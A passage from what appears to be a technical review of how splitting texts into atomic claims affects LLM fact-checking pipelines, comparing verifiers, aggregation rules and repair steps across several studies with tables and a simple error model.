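Splitting raised balanced accuracy in 17 of the 33 comparisons and lowered it in 16. Much of the difference came from the verifier. AlignScore, the weakest, gained in 11 of its 12 comparisons, while MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini together gained in only 6 of 21. With FActScore's prompt, which usually produces the most claims, these two stronger verifiers lost accuracy every time. Hu and colleagues note the same pattern in the original FELM study, where splitting helped ChatGPT as a verifier and hurt GPT-4.

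AlignScore's gains from splitting are consistent but of little practical use, because its accuracy remained close to chance. On WiCE, the best extractor raised its balanced accuracy by about 2 points, while replacing AlignScore with MiniCheck and not splitting raised it by 25. An evaluator with a weak verifier should look for a better verifier before trying to gain accuracy by splitting.

Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. A difference of 2 points on 184 answers can easily be chance, and some results changed with the splitting model. On ClaimDecomp, FActScore's prompt lowered MiniCheck's score by 2.8 points when GPT-4o-mini did the splitting but raised it by 2.0 points when Llama 3.1 8B did. MiniCheck's losses on WiCE are more convincing because they appear with all three prompts and both splitting models.

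### Why F1 can rise while accuracy doesn't

Hu and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of accepted items that are truly supported with the share of supported items that the pipeline accepts. For MiniCheck on FELM, splitting looks much more helpful by F1 than by balanced accuracy. Splitting with FActScore's prompt raised F1 from 48.1 to 67.5 but lowered balanced accuracy from 56.8 to 56.3.

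The published rates are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts. The table compares the undivided condition with FActScore's prompt.

| Dataset | Verifier | Supported answers accepted | Unsupported answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FELM | MiniCheck | 38 → 80 of 99 | 64 → 27 of 85 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 78 → 47 of 99 | 44 → 58 of 85 |
| BingChat | MiniCheck | 48 → 181 of 208 | 153 → 27 of 188 |
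| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 174 → 35 of 208 | 48 → 155 of 188 |

On FELM, splitting led MiniCheck's pipeline to accept 42 more supported answers and 37 more unsupported ones. The first change raises F1, while the second lowers it only slightly, because correctly rejected items don't enter the formula. A pipeline that accepted every FELM answer would have an F1 of 70.0, higher than MiniCheck achieved with any extractor, but a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%.

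In every row of the table, splitting mostly changed how strict the pipeline was, in opposite directions for the two verifiers. The harmonic mean may explain this. If GPT-4o-mini's scores cluster near 0 and 1, one rejected claim is enough to fail the whole answer. BingChat answers contain about 58 claims each, so if mistakes are independent, a verifier that wrongly rejected 3% of supported claims would accept only about 17% of fully supported answers, which is the share GPT-4o-mini's pipeline accepted. MiniCheck's scores may be less extreme, so that a few low ones don't pull the mean below the cut-off.

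Because the cut-off was fixed at 0.5, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of splitting from the effect of a stricter or more lenient rule. A fairer test would choose the best cut-off for each condition on separate data. Balanced accuracy is still the better of the two measures here because it counts both kinds of mistake.

### Longer and shorter inputs

If splitting helps by making a difficult text simpler, it should help more with long inputs than with short ones. Hu and colleagues tested this by changing the length of the items, with MiniCheck as the verifier.

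Splitting lowered scores by 3 to 9 points on the original WiCE sentences, but raised them by 0.1 to 1.0 points when the items were lengthened by rejoining each sentence with the ones before it in its Wikipedia section. On the full FELM answers, splitting raised scores by about 2 points with two of the three extractors. When the items were shortened by having GPT-4o turn each annotated segment of an answer into two claims, splitting lowered scores by 1 to 3 points with all three.

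Both results fit the prediction, but the first is weak evidence. Without splitting, lengthening the WiCE items cut balanced accuracy from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting recovered at most one percentage point of that loss. The labels are also doubtful, because each longer text kept the label of its last sentence. If that sentence is supported but an earlier one isn't, a pipeline that correctly rejects the text is marked wrong.

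A third experiment varied text length and the number of claims together. Hu and colleagues built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences by combining sentences that annotators had already checked in the BingChat answers. GPT-4o then split each text into exactly the number of claims they asked for. The table shows part of the resulting grid of F1 scores.

| Claims per text | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 5 sentences | 7 sentences | 9 sentences |
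|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undivided) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

A single sentence scores highest when it is left undivided and lowest when it is split into nine claims. For a text of five sentences, three claims are much better than one, and nine are worse than three. Hu and colleagues conclude that an extractor should produce no more claims than the text has sentences. That limit makes for far coarser splitting than current practice, since FActScore's prompt typically produces several claims per sentence.

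The scores are comparable within a column but less so across a row. A longer text is more likely to contain a refuted sentence, so fewer of the long texts are supported, which alone tends to lower F1. The instruction to produce an exact number of claims is also artificial. An extractor asked for nine claims from one short sentence must repeat itself or write fragments, whereas an ordinary extractor can stop earlier. The grid therefore probably exaggerates the harm of splitting short texts, but it still gives a good reason not to split every text as finely as possible.

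### A model of the trade-off

Hu and colleagues summarise their explanation in a simple model. Let $A(k)$ be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$. The original text has complexity $k_o$, and the claims have a lower average complexity $k_d$. One search goes wrong with probability $e$. Splitting requires several searches and adds extraction errors, which together spoil a share $E$ of the results. The expected accuracies are

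$$A_{\text{whole}} = A(k_o)(1-e), \qquad A_{\text{split}} = A(k_d)(1-E),$$

where $1-E = (1-E_d)(1-E_r)$, with $E_d$ for extraction errors and $E_r$ for the accumulated search errors.

The figures in the next table are invented. They assume that a search fails 5% of the time when the whole text is judged at once, and that splitting has an 8% extraction error rate and a 10% search error rate. For splitting, $1-E = 0.92 \times 0.90 = 0.828$.

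| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole text, $A(k_o)$ | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on simpler claims, $A(k_d)$ | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Result without splitting, $A(k_o) \times 0.95$ | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Result with splitting, $A(k_d) \times 0.828$ | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Splitting helps the weak verifier by about 9 points and hurts the strong one by about 7. It helps only if $A(k_d)/A(k_o)$ exceeds $(1-e)/(1-E)$, which is 1.15 here. At these noise levels, a verifier that is right about more than 87% of whole texts couldn't benefit from splitting even if it judged every claim perfectly.

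The model matches the main pattern in the data but doesn't yet explain it, because Hu and colleagues did not measure $E_d$ and $E_r$ separately. A reader could therefore account for any loss by assuming a large $E$ and for any gain by assuming a small one.

The meaning of $A(k_d)$ is also unclear. If it is the accuracy on one claim, the formula omits how mistakes compound under a strict rule. For a fully supported text with three claims, the weak verifier accepts all three only $0.85^3$, or 61%, of the time. Noise lowers this to 51%, below the 62% without splitting. If $A(k_d)$ is instead the accuracy of the combined verdict, it depends on the number of claims and the aggregation rule as well as on how simple the claims are.

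The model's assumption that every search has the same chance of failure is also questionable, because a query consisting of a 350-token answer is probably much worse than one about a single fact. Splitting could then reduce search errors instead of adding to them. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that search errors alone don't explain why splitting can fail to help. Their verifiers all worked from fixed documents, yet GPT-4 still gained almost nothing from splitting.

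### Fitting the claims to the verifier

If the best claim size depends on the verifier, an extractor could learn to produce claims of that size. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tested this with items of controlled size. They took human-annotated, single-fact claims from FActScore's ChatGPT and PerplexityAI biographies and repeatedly merged them in pairs to make items with two, four, eight and sixteen facts. They measured a verifier's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False".

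With retrieved evidence, confidence was highest on single facts for Llama 3 8B, on items with two facts for an older Llama 7B, and on items with four facts for a small T5 model trained for fact verification. The smallest possible claim is therefore not always the easiest for a model to judge, perhaps because it leaves out context that helps the verifier.

Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim in two. Its reward was the resulting rise in the verifier's confidence, since newly made claims have no human labels. They report average gains of 0.07 in confidence and 0.12 in accuracy over four fixed splitting prompts, all under the "all must pass" rule.

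The learned method is more accurate than the fixed prompts only on the PerplexityAI items. For items with four facts and retrieved evidence, it was right 66.4% of the time on PerplexityAI, compared with 40.6% to 60.1% for the fixed prompts. On ChatGPT's items it was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% to 88.7% for the fixed prompts, even though it made the verifier more confident than any fixed prompt did. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the verifier, which they consider too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims.

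A simpler explanation is also possible. For items with four facts, six of the fixed-prompt results on ChatGPT are exactly 83.5%, and five of those on PerplexityAI are exactly 39.2%. Those pipelines would get these scores if they rejected nearly everything and 83.5% of the ChatGPT items and 39.2% of the PerplexityAI items were false. A method that accepts more items would then score higher on PerplexityAI and lower on ChatGPT, even if it were no better at telling true items from false ones.

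The study compares ways of splitting only with each other, so it can't show whether a well-fitted splitter beats a verifier that reads the whole text. It also shows that confidence is a risky substitute for accuracy when choosing how finely to split.

### CREDENCE and the majority rule

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) reports the largest recent gains. Its extractor splits compound sentences, then uses fixed rules to check for duplicates, missing names, dates or numbers, and claims that still contain two statements. If the rules find a fault, the system repairs the list. The prompt also requires the model to keep verbs such as "said" and "claimed", so that a reported opinion doesn't turn into a statement of fact.

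Tran and colleagues measured the effect on fact-checking using a version of Qwen3-8B trained for entailment as the verifier. For each of five public benchmarks, they ran it on the undivided claims, on CREDENCE's claims, and on claims from a FActScore-style prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Undivided | CREDENCE | FActScore-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia facts) | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
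| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIAR-PLUS (political claims) | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| CovidFact (claims about COVID) | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |

CREDENCE gained 0.2 to 25.8 points. With the same verifier, the FActScore-style prompt lost accuracy on three of the five benchmarks. In one case, the prompt dropped the "1,000" from a claim about a period of 1,000 years. How an extractor splits a text therefore matters at least as much as whether it splits it. As with AlignScore, the gains were largest where the verifier was close to chance when judging the whole text, and smallest on FEVER, where it was already about 90% accurate.

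SciFact has 64 supported and 124 refuted claims, so a verifier that always answered "refuted" would be right 66% of the time, well above the accuracy of judging each claim whole. The 25.8-point gain from splitting corresponds to about 48 more correct verdicts, but by Tran and colleagues' count, only 12% of the claims, or about 23, join two or more assertions with a conjunction. Even if splitting had corrected all of those, more than half of the gain would have to come from something else, such as claims that combine assertions in other ways, clearer wording, or an aggregation rule that answers "refuted" more often.

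The aggregation rule is uncertain because the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. In the description of the experiment, a compound claim receives the label that most of its parts receive. In the discussion of SciFact, the rule is not a majority vote, and one refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim.

The difference matters a great deal for a claim that is false if any part of it is false. One of the paper's examples is the claim that APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, increases production of one protein, increases a chemical change in another, and causes certain neurons to degenerate. The first two parts are true and the third is false, so even with a perfect verifier, a majority vote would wrongly accept the claim. Marrow's biography would also pass, by eight claims to two.

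A majority vote does protect against mistakes by the verifier. As an example, the invented verifier from the earlier calculations passes 95% of supported claims and rejects 90% of unsupported ones, and we assume its mistakes are independent.

| Sentence with three claims | "All must pass" | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| All three supported: chance that it passes | 86% | 99% |
| One unsupported: chance that the rule rejects it | 91% | 9% |

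The majority rule almost never rejects a true sentence, but it misses nine in ten sentences with a single false part. It suits judging whether a text is mostly right, but it is the wrong rule for labels like SciFact's. If CREDENCE used it, the APOE4 example can't illustrate how the gain came about. If CREDENCE used the strict rule, some of the gain may come from rejecting more claims on a benchmark where two thirds of them are false.

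*FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the strict rule to complex claims checked against fixed evidence. Accuracy was higher when the extracted claims were faithful and self-contained, but repetition made little difference. This is expected under the strict rule, because repeating a false claim doesn't change whether the list contains one. Under a majority vote, listing the false part of the APOE4 claim three times would change the verdict.

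### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

All the experiments so far split the text under evaluation. When a reference answer is available, an evaluator can also split the reference and check whether the answer covers each part. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four designs, each of which uses a single call to a model:

- *Answer-side*: the judge breaks the answer into claims and checks each one against the reference.
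- *Whole-text*: the judge applies a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, with an instruction not to list claims.
- *Reference-side*: the judge breaks the reference into claims and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- *Both sides*: the judge does both kinds of splitting.

The judge then labels the answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported.

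Zhang took 200 questions from each of three benchmarks and made two answers per question. The first answer copied the reference exactly. In TruthfulQA, the second was a false answer, typically a common misconception. In ASQA, whose questions have several possible readings, the second answer covered only the first half of the readings. In QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, the second answer gave only the first half of the list. The table gives the range of accuracies, in percent, for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

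| Design | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-side | 96.3–97.8 | 55.0–77.8 | 92.8–97.5 |
| Whole-text | 93.0–97.0 | 69.8–85.0 | 99.3–99.8 |
| Reference-side | 95.5–98.5 | 86.8–97.5 | 99.5–99.8 |
| Both sides | 96.8–98.0 | 75.5–90.0 | 98.3–99.3 |

On ASQA, splitting the answer was 7 to 15.5 points less accurate than judging it whole, and it used more tokens. Zhang ran Sonnet 4.6 on these two designs only and found the same pattern. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate than the whole-text rubric and used 28% to 29% more tokens. On QAMPARI, the differences were smaller, and the rubric was almost perfect while using far fewer tokens.

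One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives July 1923 for the bridge and October 1928 for its arch, while the shortened answer gives only the first date. Every claim in that answer is correct, so the judge that split the answer into claims labelled it supported. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of such incomplete answers when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference.

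Splitting the answer was better than the rubric at catching misconceptions. One answer to the question of which side of the road you have to drive on was "the right", but the reference answer is that it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 labeled this answer partially supported when it used the rubric, but correctly labeled it unsupported when it split the answer. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer matched or beat the rubric with all four judges, although the advantage was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6.

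#### Did the splitting cause the difference?

The ASQA comparison might be unfair because the rubric mentions completeness and the main answer-side prompt doesn't. Zhang therefore tested a second answer-side prompt that asks for completeness on 50 ASQA rows. Opus 4.6 still got 78% right with this prompt, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the rubric.

In another check, Zhang gave the judges the rubric and the instruction not to split, but asked them to fill in the answer-side fields, which list supported and unsupported claims. On the same 50 rows, Opus 4.6 scored 80%, compared with 78% for splitting the answer and 88% for the ordinary rubric. GPT-4.1 scored 62%, compared with 58% and 72%. The ordinary rubric's output has a field for "unsupported or missing points", while the answer-side output has nowhere to record an omission. The sample is small, but the results suggest that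 much of the loss may come from the output format.

A further doubt is that every design requested the verdict before the lists. In 79% of the answer-side and whole-text outputs, the three main judges returned only the requested object. Unless a judge used hidden reasoning, it probably chose the verdict in those outputs before listing any claims. The experiment therefore compares four realistic prompts, but it provides weaker evidence about pipelines that check each claim in a separate call and combine the verdicts in code.

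#### When the labels follow another standard

The results also depend on how Zhang constructed the labels. An ASQA answer counts as partial because it lacks half of the reference, and a judge that splits the reference checks for almost exactly that. Its high score shows that it penalizes incomplete answers, which is different from judging facts well.

To see how much this matters, Zhang personally labelled 60 of the rows, 20 from each dataset. These labels differed from the constructed ones on nine rows, all ASQA answers that Zhang considered correct but incomplete. One answer gives December 6, 1865, the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covers its passage by Congress. The table shows how many rows each design labelled correctly.

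| Judge | Labels | Answer-side | Whole-text | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6 | Zhang's | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | Zhang's | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Zhang's | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The order reverses for all three judges. The reference-side design goes from first to last, and splitting the answer moves ahead of the whole-text rubric by only one or two rows. Because that lead is so small, and the labels come from a single person who may have seen the judges' verdicts, the check can't establish which design is best at judging facts. But the same nine rows decide the order each time, and the only disagreement about them is whether a correct answer must also be complete.

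Zhang also tested 100 answers that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had written to ASQA questions, each in full and in a shortened version. With every judge, the whole-text rubric again matched the labels more often than splitting the answer did. The reference-side design accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers, because a good answer to an ambiguous question rarely covers everything in the reference. The labels are poor because nobody checked that the full answers were complete, and a quarter of the "shortened" versions were the full answer with an extra full stop. Still, an evaluator who splits the reference will probably reject many answers that a reader would find adequate.

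## Correcting one step at a time

Comparing a pipeline with whole-text judgment shows which is more accurate, but not which of the pipeline's steps reduced accuracy. A more direct experiment is to replace one step's output with a correct or repaired version and run the other steps as before. The change in the final result is the effect of that step's mistakes.

In the earlier example, the score of Marrow's biography rose from 0.80 to 0.90 when the extractor turned "two expeditions to Nepal" into "an expedition to Nepal". If an experimenter restores the correct claim and reruns the same search and verifier, the score returns to 0.80, so the extraction error had raised the score by 0.10.

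Some of these experiments measure only how much the score changes. Others compare the score with human labels before and after the correction, which is stronger evidence because a score can change a lot without becoming more accurate.

### Correct labels and matched evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, corrected two steps, separately and together. They used 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 claims using FActScore's method, and the researchers checked the claims by hand. Three doctoral students labelled the claims true, false or unverified, using news articles from within two days of the event, and marked the sentences that justified each label. Their chance-corrected agreement on a shared set of 300 claims was 0.81.

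This gave the researchers correct claim labels in place of a verifier's output, and evidence matched to each claim in place of search results. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from 2025, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. Akhter and colleagues left out the rumours that nobody had been able to verify, about 31% of the total.

In the baseline, the model received the undivided rumour and all its articles. In the other conditions, it also received the claims, each followed by either its own matched sentences or the full set of articles. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours. The baseline macro-F1 was 0.564.

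| Claim labels in the prompt | Evidence matched to each claim | Same evidence repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| None | 0.549 | 0.581 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| Predicted by a graph neural network | 0.584 | 0.442 |

With correct labels and matched evidence, splitting raised macro-F1 by 0.063 and fixed about two wrong verdicts for each new one it caused. With correct labels and repeated evidence, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance. Akhter and colleagues also tried repeated evidence without labels on two other fact-checking datasets. Macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact and hardly changed on 163 claims from COVID-Fact.

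The top left figure in the table is the most informative. Even with human labels for every claim and human-selected evidence, the model reached only 0.627. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from the last step, in which the model combines the claims into one verdict, or from the rumours' own labels.

Aggregation is hard because some claims matter more than others. One rumour reported that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The jet was carrying 150 people, so one of the rumour's four claims is false, but its correct label is still "true" because the number is a detail. A rule requiring every claim to pass would reject this rumour, while a majority vote would accept other rumours whose one false claim is the central one. Akhter and colleagues used only a language model for aggregation and left fixed rules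 to later work.

The experiment changes more than one thing at a time. Annotators chose the matched sentences to justify their labels, so those sentences reveal part of the answer, and no search engine would return such a clean selection. The researchers also told the model that a claim can be true even if some evidence is incomplete when it judged undivided rumours, but told it not to trust the claim labels blindly when it judged matched evidence. Repeating the articles makes the prompts much longer, and the researchers cut off anything beyond 40,960 tokens. Any of these differences could account for a few hundredths of macro-F1.

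The rows with predicted labels also use less data than the rows with correct labels. The graph neural network, a small model that processes the tweets and articles as a linked structure, needed training data, so the predicted-label rows come from a held-out test set, while the correct-label rows use the full dataset. Judging by the published label shares, the test set has 78 rumours (39 true, 16 false and 23 unverified), so a single false rumour shifts balanced accuracy by about 3 points. The drop from 0.627 to 0.596 therefore isn't a clean measure of the effect of the verifier's mistakes. The drop from 0.587 to 0.434 is much larger and appears with both predictors, so I would guess that those mistakes caused part of it.

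### Does abstaining limit the damage?

Akhter and colleagues conclude that a predictor which abstains when it is unsure passes on less error than one that commits to wrong answers. This is plausible, because a wrong "false" can push the next step towards the wrong verdict, while "unverified" gives it little information. The graph network abstained on 35% of claims and Qwen3-14B on 16%. When they committed to an answer on a claim that the evidence could settle, their accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for the graph network and 64.6% for Qwen3-14B.

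The final scores don't support the conclusion. With matched evidence, the more cautious graph network led to a macro-F1 of 0.584 (standard deviation 0.12 across runs), below the 0.596 for Qwen3-14B. With repeated evidence, its macro-F1 was 0.008 higher than Qwen3-14B's, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

A better argument for their view is that the graph network labelled single claims much worse than Qwen3-14B, with a macro-F1 of 0.46 against 0.57, yet the final scores were about the same. Its abstentions may have limited the harm. But results this noisy could easily hide a large difference in either direction, and the two predictors differ in much more than caution.

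The published error rates are also hard to reconcile with the dataset. They imply that the test set has 51 false claims, of which the graph network found 2 and Qwen3-14B found 16, but the dataset's label proportions imply only about 21. A cleaner test would change a random half of one predictor's wrong labels to "unverified" and keep the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

### Repairing the list of claims

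Extraction is easier to correct, because a person can read the text and rewrite the list of claims. *VetScore* checks whether the quotations cited in veterinary answers support what the answers state, and it gives more weight to claims that could harm an animal if they were wrong. Its developers read the claims extracted from 120 passages and found faults in 11 of the lists. Five lists changed the meaning of the passage, three did not split the claims finely enough, two had unresolved references, and one contained claims with no useful content. For example, one passage linked early death to the combination of old age and a brain lesion, but the extractor added a claim for each factor alone.

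The developers rewrote the 11 faulty lists and ran the later steps again. The scores of the affected passages, which range from 0 to 1, changed by 0.07 on average. The average change across all 120 passages was 0.006.

Individual scores changed unevenly. Four didn't change, and all of them were exactly 0 or 1, which makes sense because dividing a passage differently can't change its score if every claim gets the same verdict. Five of the other seven went down, so the faults had mostly inflated the scores. The net bias over the sample is still only about 0.003, which is negligible for an average over many passages. But the largest change was from 1.00 to 0.73, and a vet who relied on that passage's original perfect score would have missed an unsupported statement.

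The small effect was found with a recent extractor on short passages, most about a sentence long. Hu and colleagues found much larger effects with older methods. They gave a model the extracted lists and definitions of their four kinds of extraction error, and asked it to find the errors and revise the lists. GPT-4o-mini then verified the revised claims as before. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent and includes the undivided condition from their main comparison.

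| Dataset | Undivided | FActScore's prompt, before → after revision | VeriScore's prompt, before → after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDecomp | 58.4 | 58.1 → 58.6 | 59.4 → 59.9 |
| FELM | 65.3 | 57.9 → 67.0 | 67.3 → 68.3 |
| BingChat | 54.6 | 49.9 → 56.7 | 54.2 → 55.2 |

Revision helped in all six cases, but the gain exceeded one point only when FActScore's prompt was used on whole answers. That setup had produced the longest lists and the pipeline's worst results. There was less to correct in VeriScore's lists.

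Some of the gain from revision may come from having fewer claims. The instructions allowed the model to return a text whole if it needed no splitting, and one of the worked examples merges three claims about the Arctic Ocean back into one. The counts also suggest this. On FELM, the revised FActScore pipeline accepted 72 of 99 supported answers, up from 47, and rejected 52 of 85 unsupported ones, down from 58. That is only two more correct verdicts than the same verifier gave without any splitting. On BingChat, the revised pipeline accepted 174 of 208 supported answers, the same number as without splitting. The test is good evidence that FActScore's lists were causing errors, but it doesn't show whether the revision reduced those errors by producing better claims or simply fewer of them. Reporting the length of the revised lists would have helped considerably to settle this.

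Deleting bad claims automatically is a repair that takes less work. Wanner and colleagues compared seven extractors on biographies by 12 models, then removed every claim that the source sentence didn't support and rescored the biographies. The score rose in 80 of 84 combinations of extractor and model. The average rose from 33.0% to 37.2% with WiCE's prompt, and from 24.1% to 27.6% with PredPatt, the least faithful extractor.

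I doubt these increases measure extraction errors. The filter removed 0.2 of the 20.2 claims that WiCE's prompt produced per biography. Even if every removed claim had counted against the biography, the filter would have raised precision from 33.0% to only about 33.3% for a list of average length.

Refusals are a more likely explanation. In some of the replies, a model apologises for having no information about the person. Such a reply had counted as zero in the average, but may drop out if the filter removes all its claims. ChatGPT's score with WiCE's prompt rose from 51.4% to 60.2%. Dropping zero scores for about 15% of its replies would produce that rise. ChatGPT declined 14% of prompts in the human-annotated test by Min and colleagues.

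The three Alpaca models give a better estimate of filtering's effect, because the source sentences supported about 99% of the claims that FActScore's prompt extracted from their biographies, so filtering could remove few whole replies. Their scores changed by between −0.1 and +0.7 points. Filtering is still a sensible precaution against invented claims, as Wanner and colleagues recommend, but it can't restore claims that the extractor left out, and the filtering model can delete good claims.

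### What a later step can repair

Sometimes an evaluator can't fix the early step and adds a check after it instead. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tested how much such a check can recover. Its pipeline splits each claim into up to six questions (who, what, when, where, why and how), and a model copies the text in the evidence that answers each one. The simplest version accepts the claim if the copied text covers the questions without contradiction. A second version, SIFT, uses the same questions and copied text, then checks the verdict against the full claim.

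The table shows accuracy in percent on FEVER, whose claims are short and usually need one piece of evidence. The last column shows accuracy when ordinary splitting into claims replaces the six fixed questions.

| Model | Whole claim | Six questions | Six questions, then full-claim check | Ordinary splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 64.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7 | 61.1 | 78.7 | 93.3 |

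Forcing a short claim into six slots lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. The full-claim check recovered most of this loss for Qwen and a little under two thirds for Gemma. Across three models and four datasets, the six questions lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve model-dataset pairs, and the check recovered 53% of the loss.

On FEVER, replacing the splitting method worked better than repairing its results afterwards, but that doesn't generalise. Across the eight comparisons Dey and Collomosse report for these two models, ordinary splitting and the late check each did better in four. FEVER's claims are also so short that ordinary splitting leaves many of them nearly whole.

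Dey and Collomosse then added a second late check, a fixed rule that can keep, withdraw or reinstate a verdict. The rule uses scores from a separate entailment model, which processes the evidence documents three sentences at a time. They measured how often the text quoted for a "supported" verdict entails the claim. For Llama 3.1 8B on 5PILS, a dataset with several retrieved documents per claim, this share rose from 66% to 87%, and accuracy rose from 70.5% to 73.7%. Using the same entailment model for both the rule and the measurement favours the rule, but the share also rose, from 57% to 71%, when measured with a different model, MiniCheck.

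The rule reduced one kind of error on every dataset, namely bad combinations of correctly extracted text. Suppose one document mentions Marrow's expedition to Nepal and another mentions a botanist who led two expeditions to Bhutan. Each fragment of "Marrow led two expeditions to Nepal" then has some support, although neither document supports the whole claim. Since all the fragments are available to later steps, one that compares them with the full claim can detect the mismatch.

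Most errors about the wrong person or the wrong property remained. In these cases the model had copied text about a different Marrow, or about her joining an expedition when the claim is that she led one. It had never extracted the sentence that would settle the claim, so a later check couldn't quote it. Dey and Collomosse therefore expect further progress to come from better extraction.

This limit applies more strictly to the quoted evidence than to the verdict. Their rule can still withdraw a verdict whose quotation is weak, and because the entailment model reads the original documents, it can also reinstate a verdict based on a passage that extraction missed. However, withdrawing verdicts may lower accuracy. For Gemma on DP, the other dataset with retrieved documents, the quoted text entailed the claim more often, but accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.7%, a drop that could be due to chance.

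The errors a later step can repair depend on its input. A verifier that received the biography as well as the list of claims could detect that the extractor had left out Marrow's medal or changed "two expeditions" to "an expedition". However, including the original text uses more tokens and gives up some of the simplicity that was the reason for splitting the evaluation into steps.

The late checks also matter less with a stronger model. For Qwen3-14B, the largest model in the study, the second check changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.1 points. All the models here are small by 2026 standards, so the size of the repairs probably won't carry over to current judges, but the limit on missing text should still apply.

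### Why the effect depends on the other steps

The effect of correcting one step depends on the other steps too. For example, the extractor might drop the "two" from the claim about Marrow's expeditions and, in the same run, the verifier might wrongly reject the claim about her birthplace.

| | Verifier makes its mistake | Verifier corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor makes its mistake | 0.80 | 0.90 |
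| Extractor corrected | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The uncorrected pipeline gives the right score only because the errors in its two steps cancel. Correcting either step alone makes the score wrong by 0.10, and correcting both leaves the score unchanged. An experimenter who tried only one correction would conclude that it made the pipeline worse.

The same thing happens with averages. The verifier's errors shrink the effect of a repair by the factor $s+c-1$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), just as they shrink a difference between two systems, so a poor verifier makes extraction errors look less important than they are. If repairing the extraction changes the list's true precision by 10 points, the score moves by 8.5 points with the invented verifier from the earlier examples, but by only 3 points with a weak one ($s = 0.70$, $c = 0.60$).

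The effect of correcting the verifier depends on the precision of the texts. With the invented verifier, the correction adds 5 points on texts without errors but subtracts 2.5 points on texts with a precision of one half.

Akhter and colleagues' results show such a dependence in real data. Supplying correct labels raised macro-F1 by 0.078 when the evidence matched the claims but by only 0.006 when it was repeated. Matching the evidence raised macro-F1 by 0.040 when the model had correct labels but lowered it by 0.032 when it did not, so matched evidence has no single effect on the score.

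The effect of a correction also depends on the aggregation rule. If VetScore had used "all must pass" instead of a weighted share, rewriting the 11 faulty lists would have changed the result only for the passage whose score fell from 1.00 to 0.73. The other six passages whose scores changed contained an unsupported claim both before and after the rewrite, so they would have failed either way.

Anyone who suspects errors in two steps should therefore test all four combinations of original and corrected output, as in the Marrow table. The main expense is human labelling, because a correct verdict applies only to the claim as worded. A human verdict on "two expeditions to Nepal" can't be reused for "an expedition to Nepal", so people have to label both the extractor's list and the corrected list wherever the two differ.

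## Pipelines checked against human annotation

Researchers compare pipelines with human annotators in two ways. Some measure how often the verifier gives individual claims the same label as people did, while others compare only the final scores, measuring how close a system's average comes to the human figure.

The two tests can give opposite results, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in the average. These offsetting errors may not matter to a developer who only wants an average for each system, but they matter a great deal to one who wants to find the false statements in an answer or reward a model for each true claim.

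### The automatic version of FActScore

Min and colleagues ran both tests in 2023 on the biographies their annotators had labelled. A verifier labelled each claim "True" or "False" using five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. One verifier was ChatGPT. Another combined Inst-LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with a second check that hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is, given the Wikipedia text. This combined verifier accepts a claim only if both checks do.

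The F1 scores in the table measure how well each verifier found the unsupported claims. All figures are percentages.

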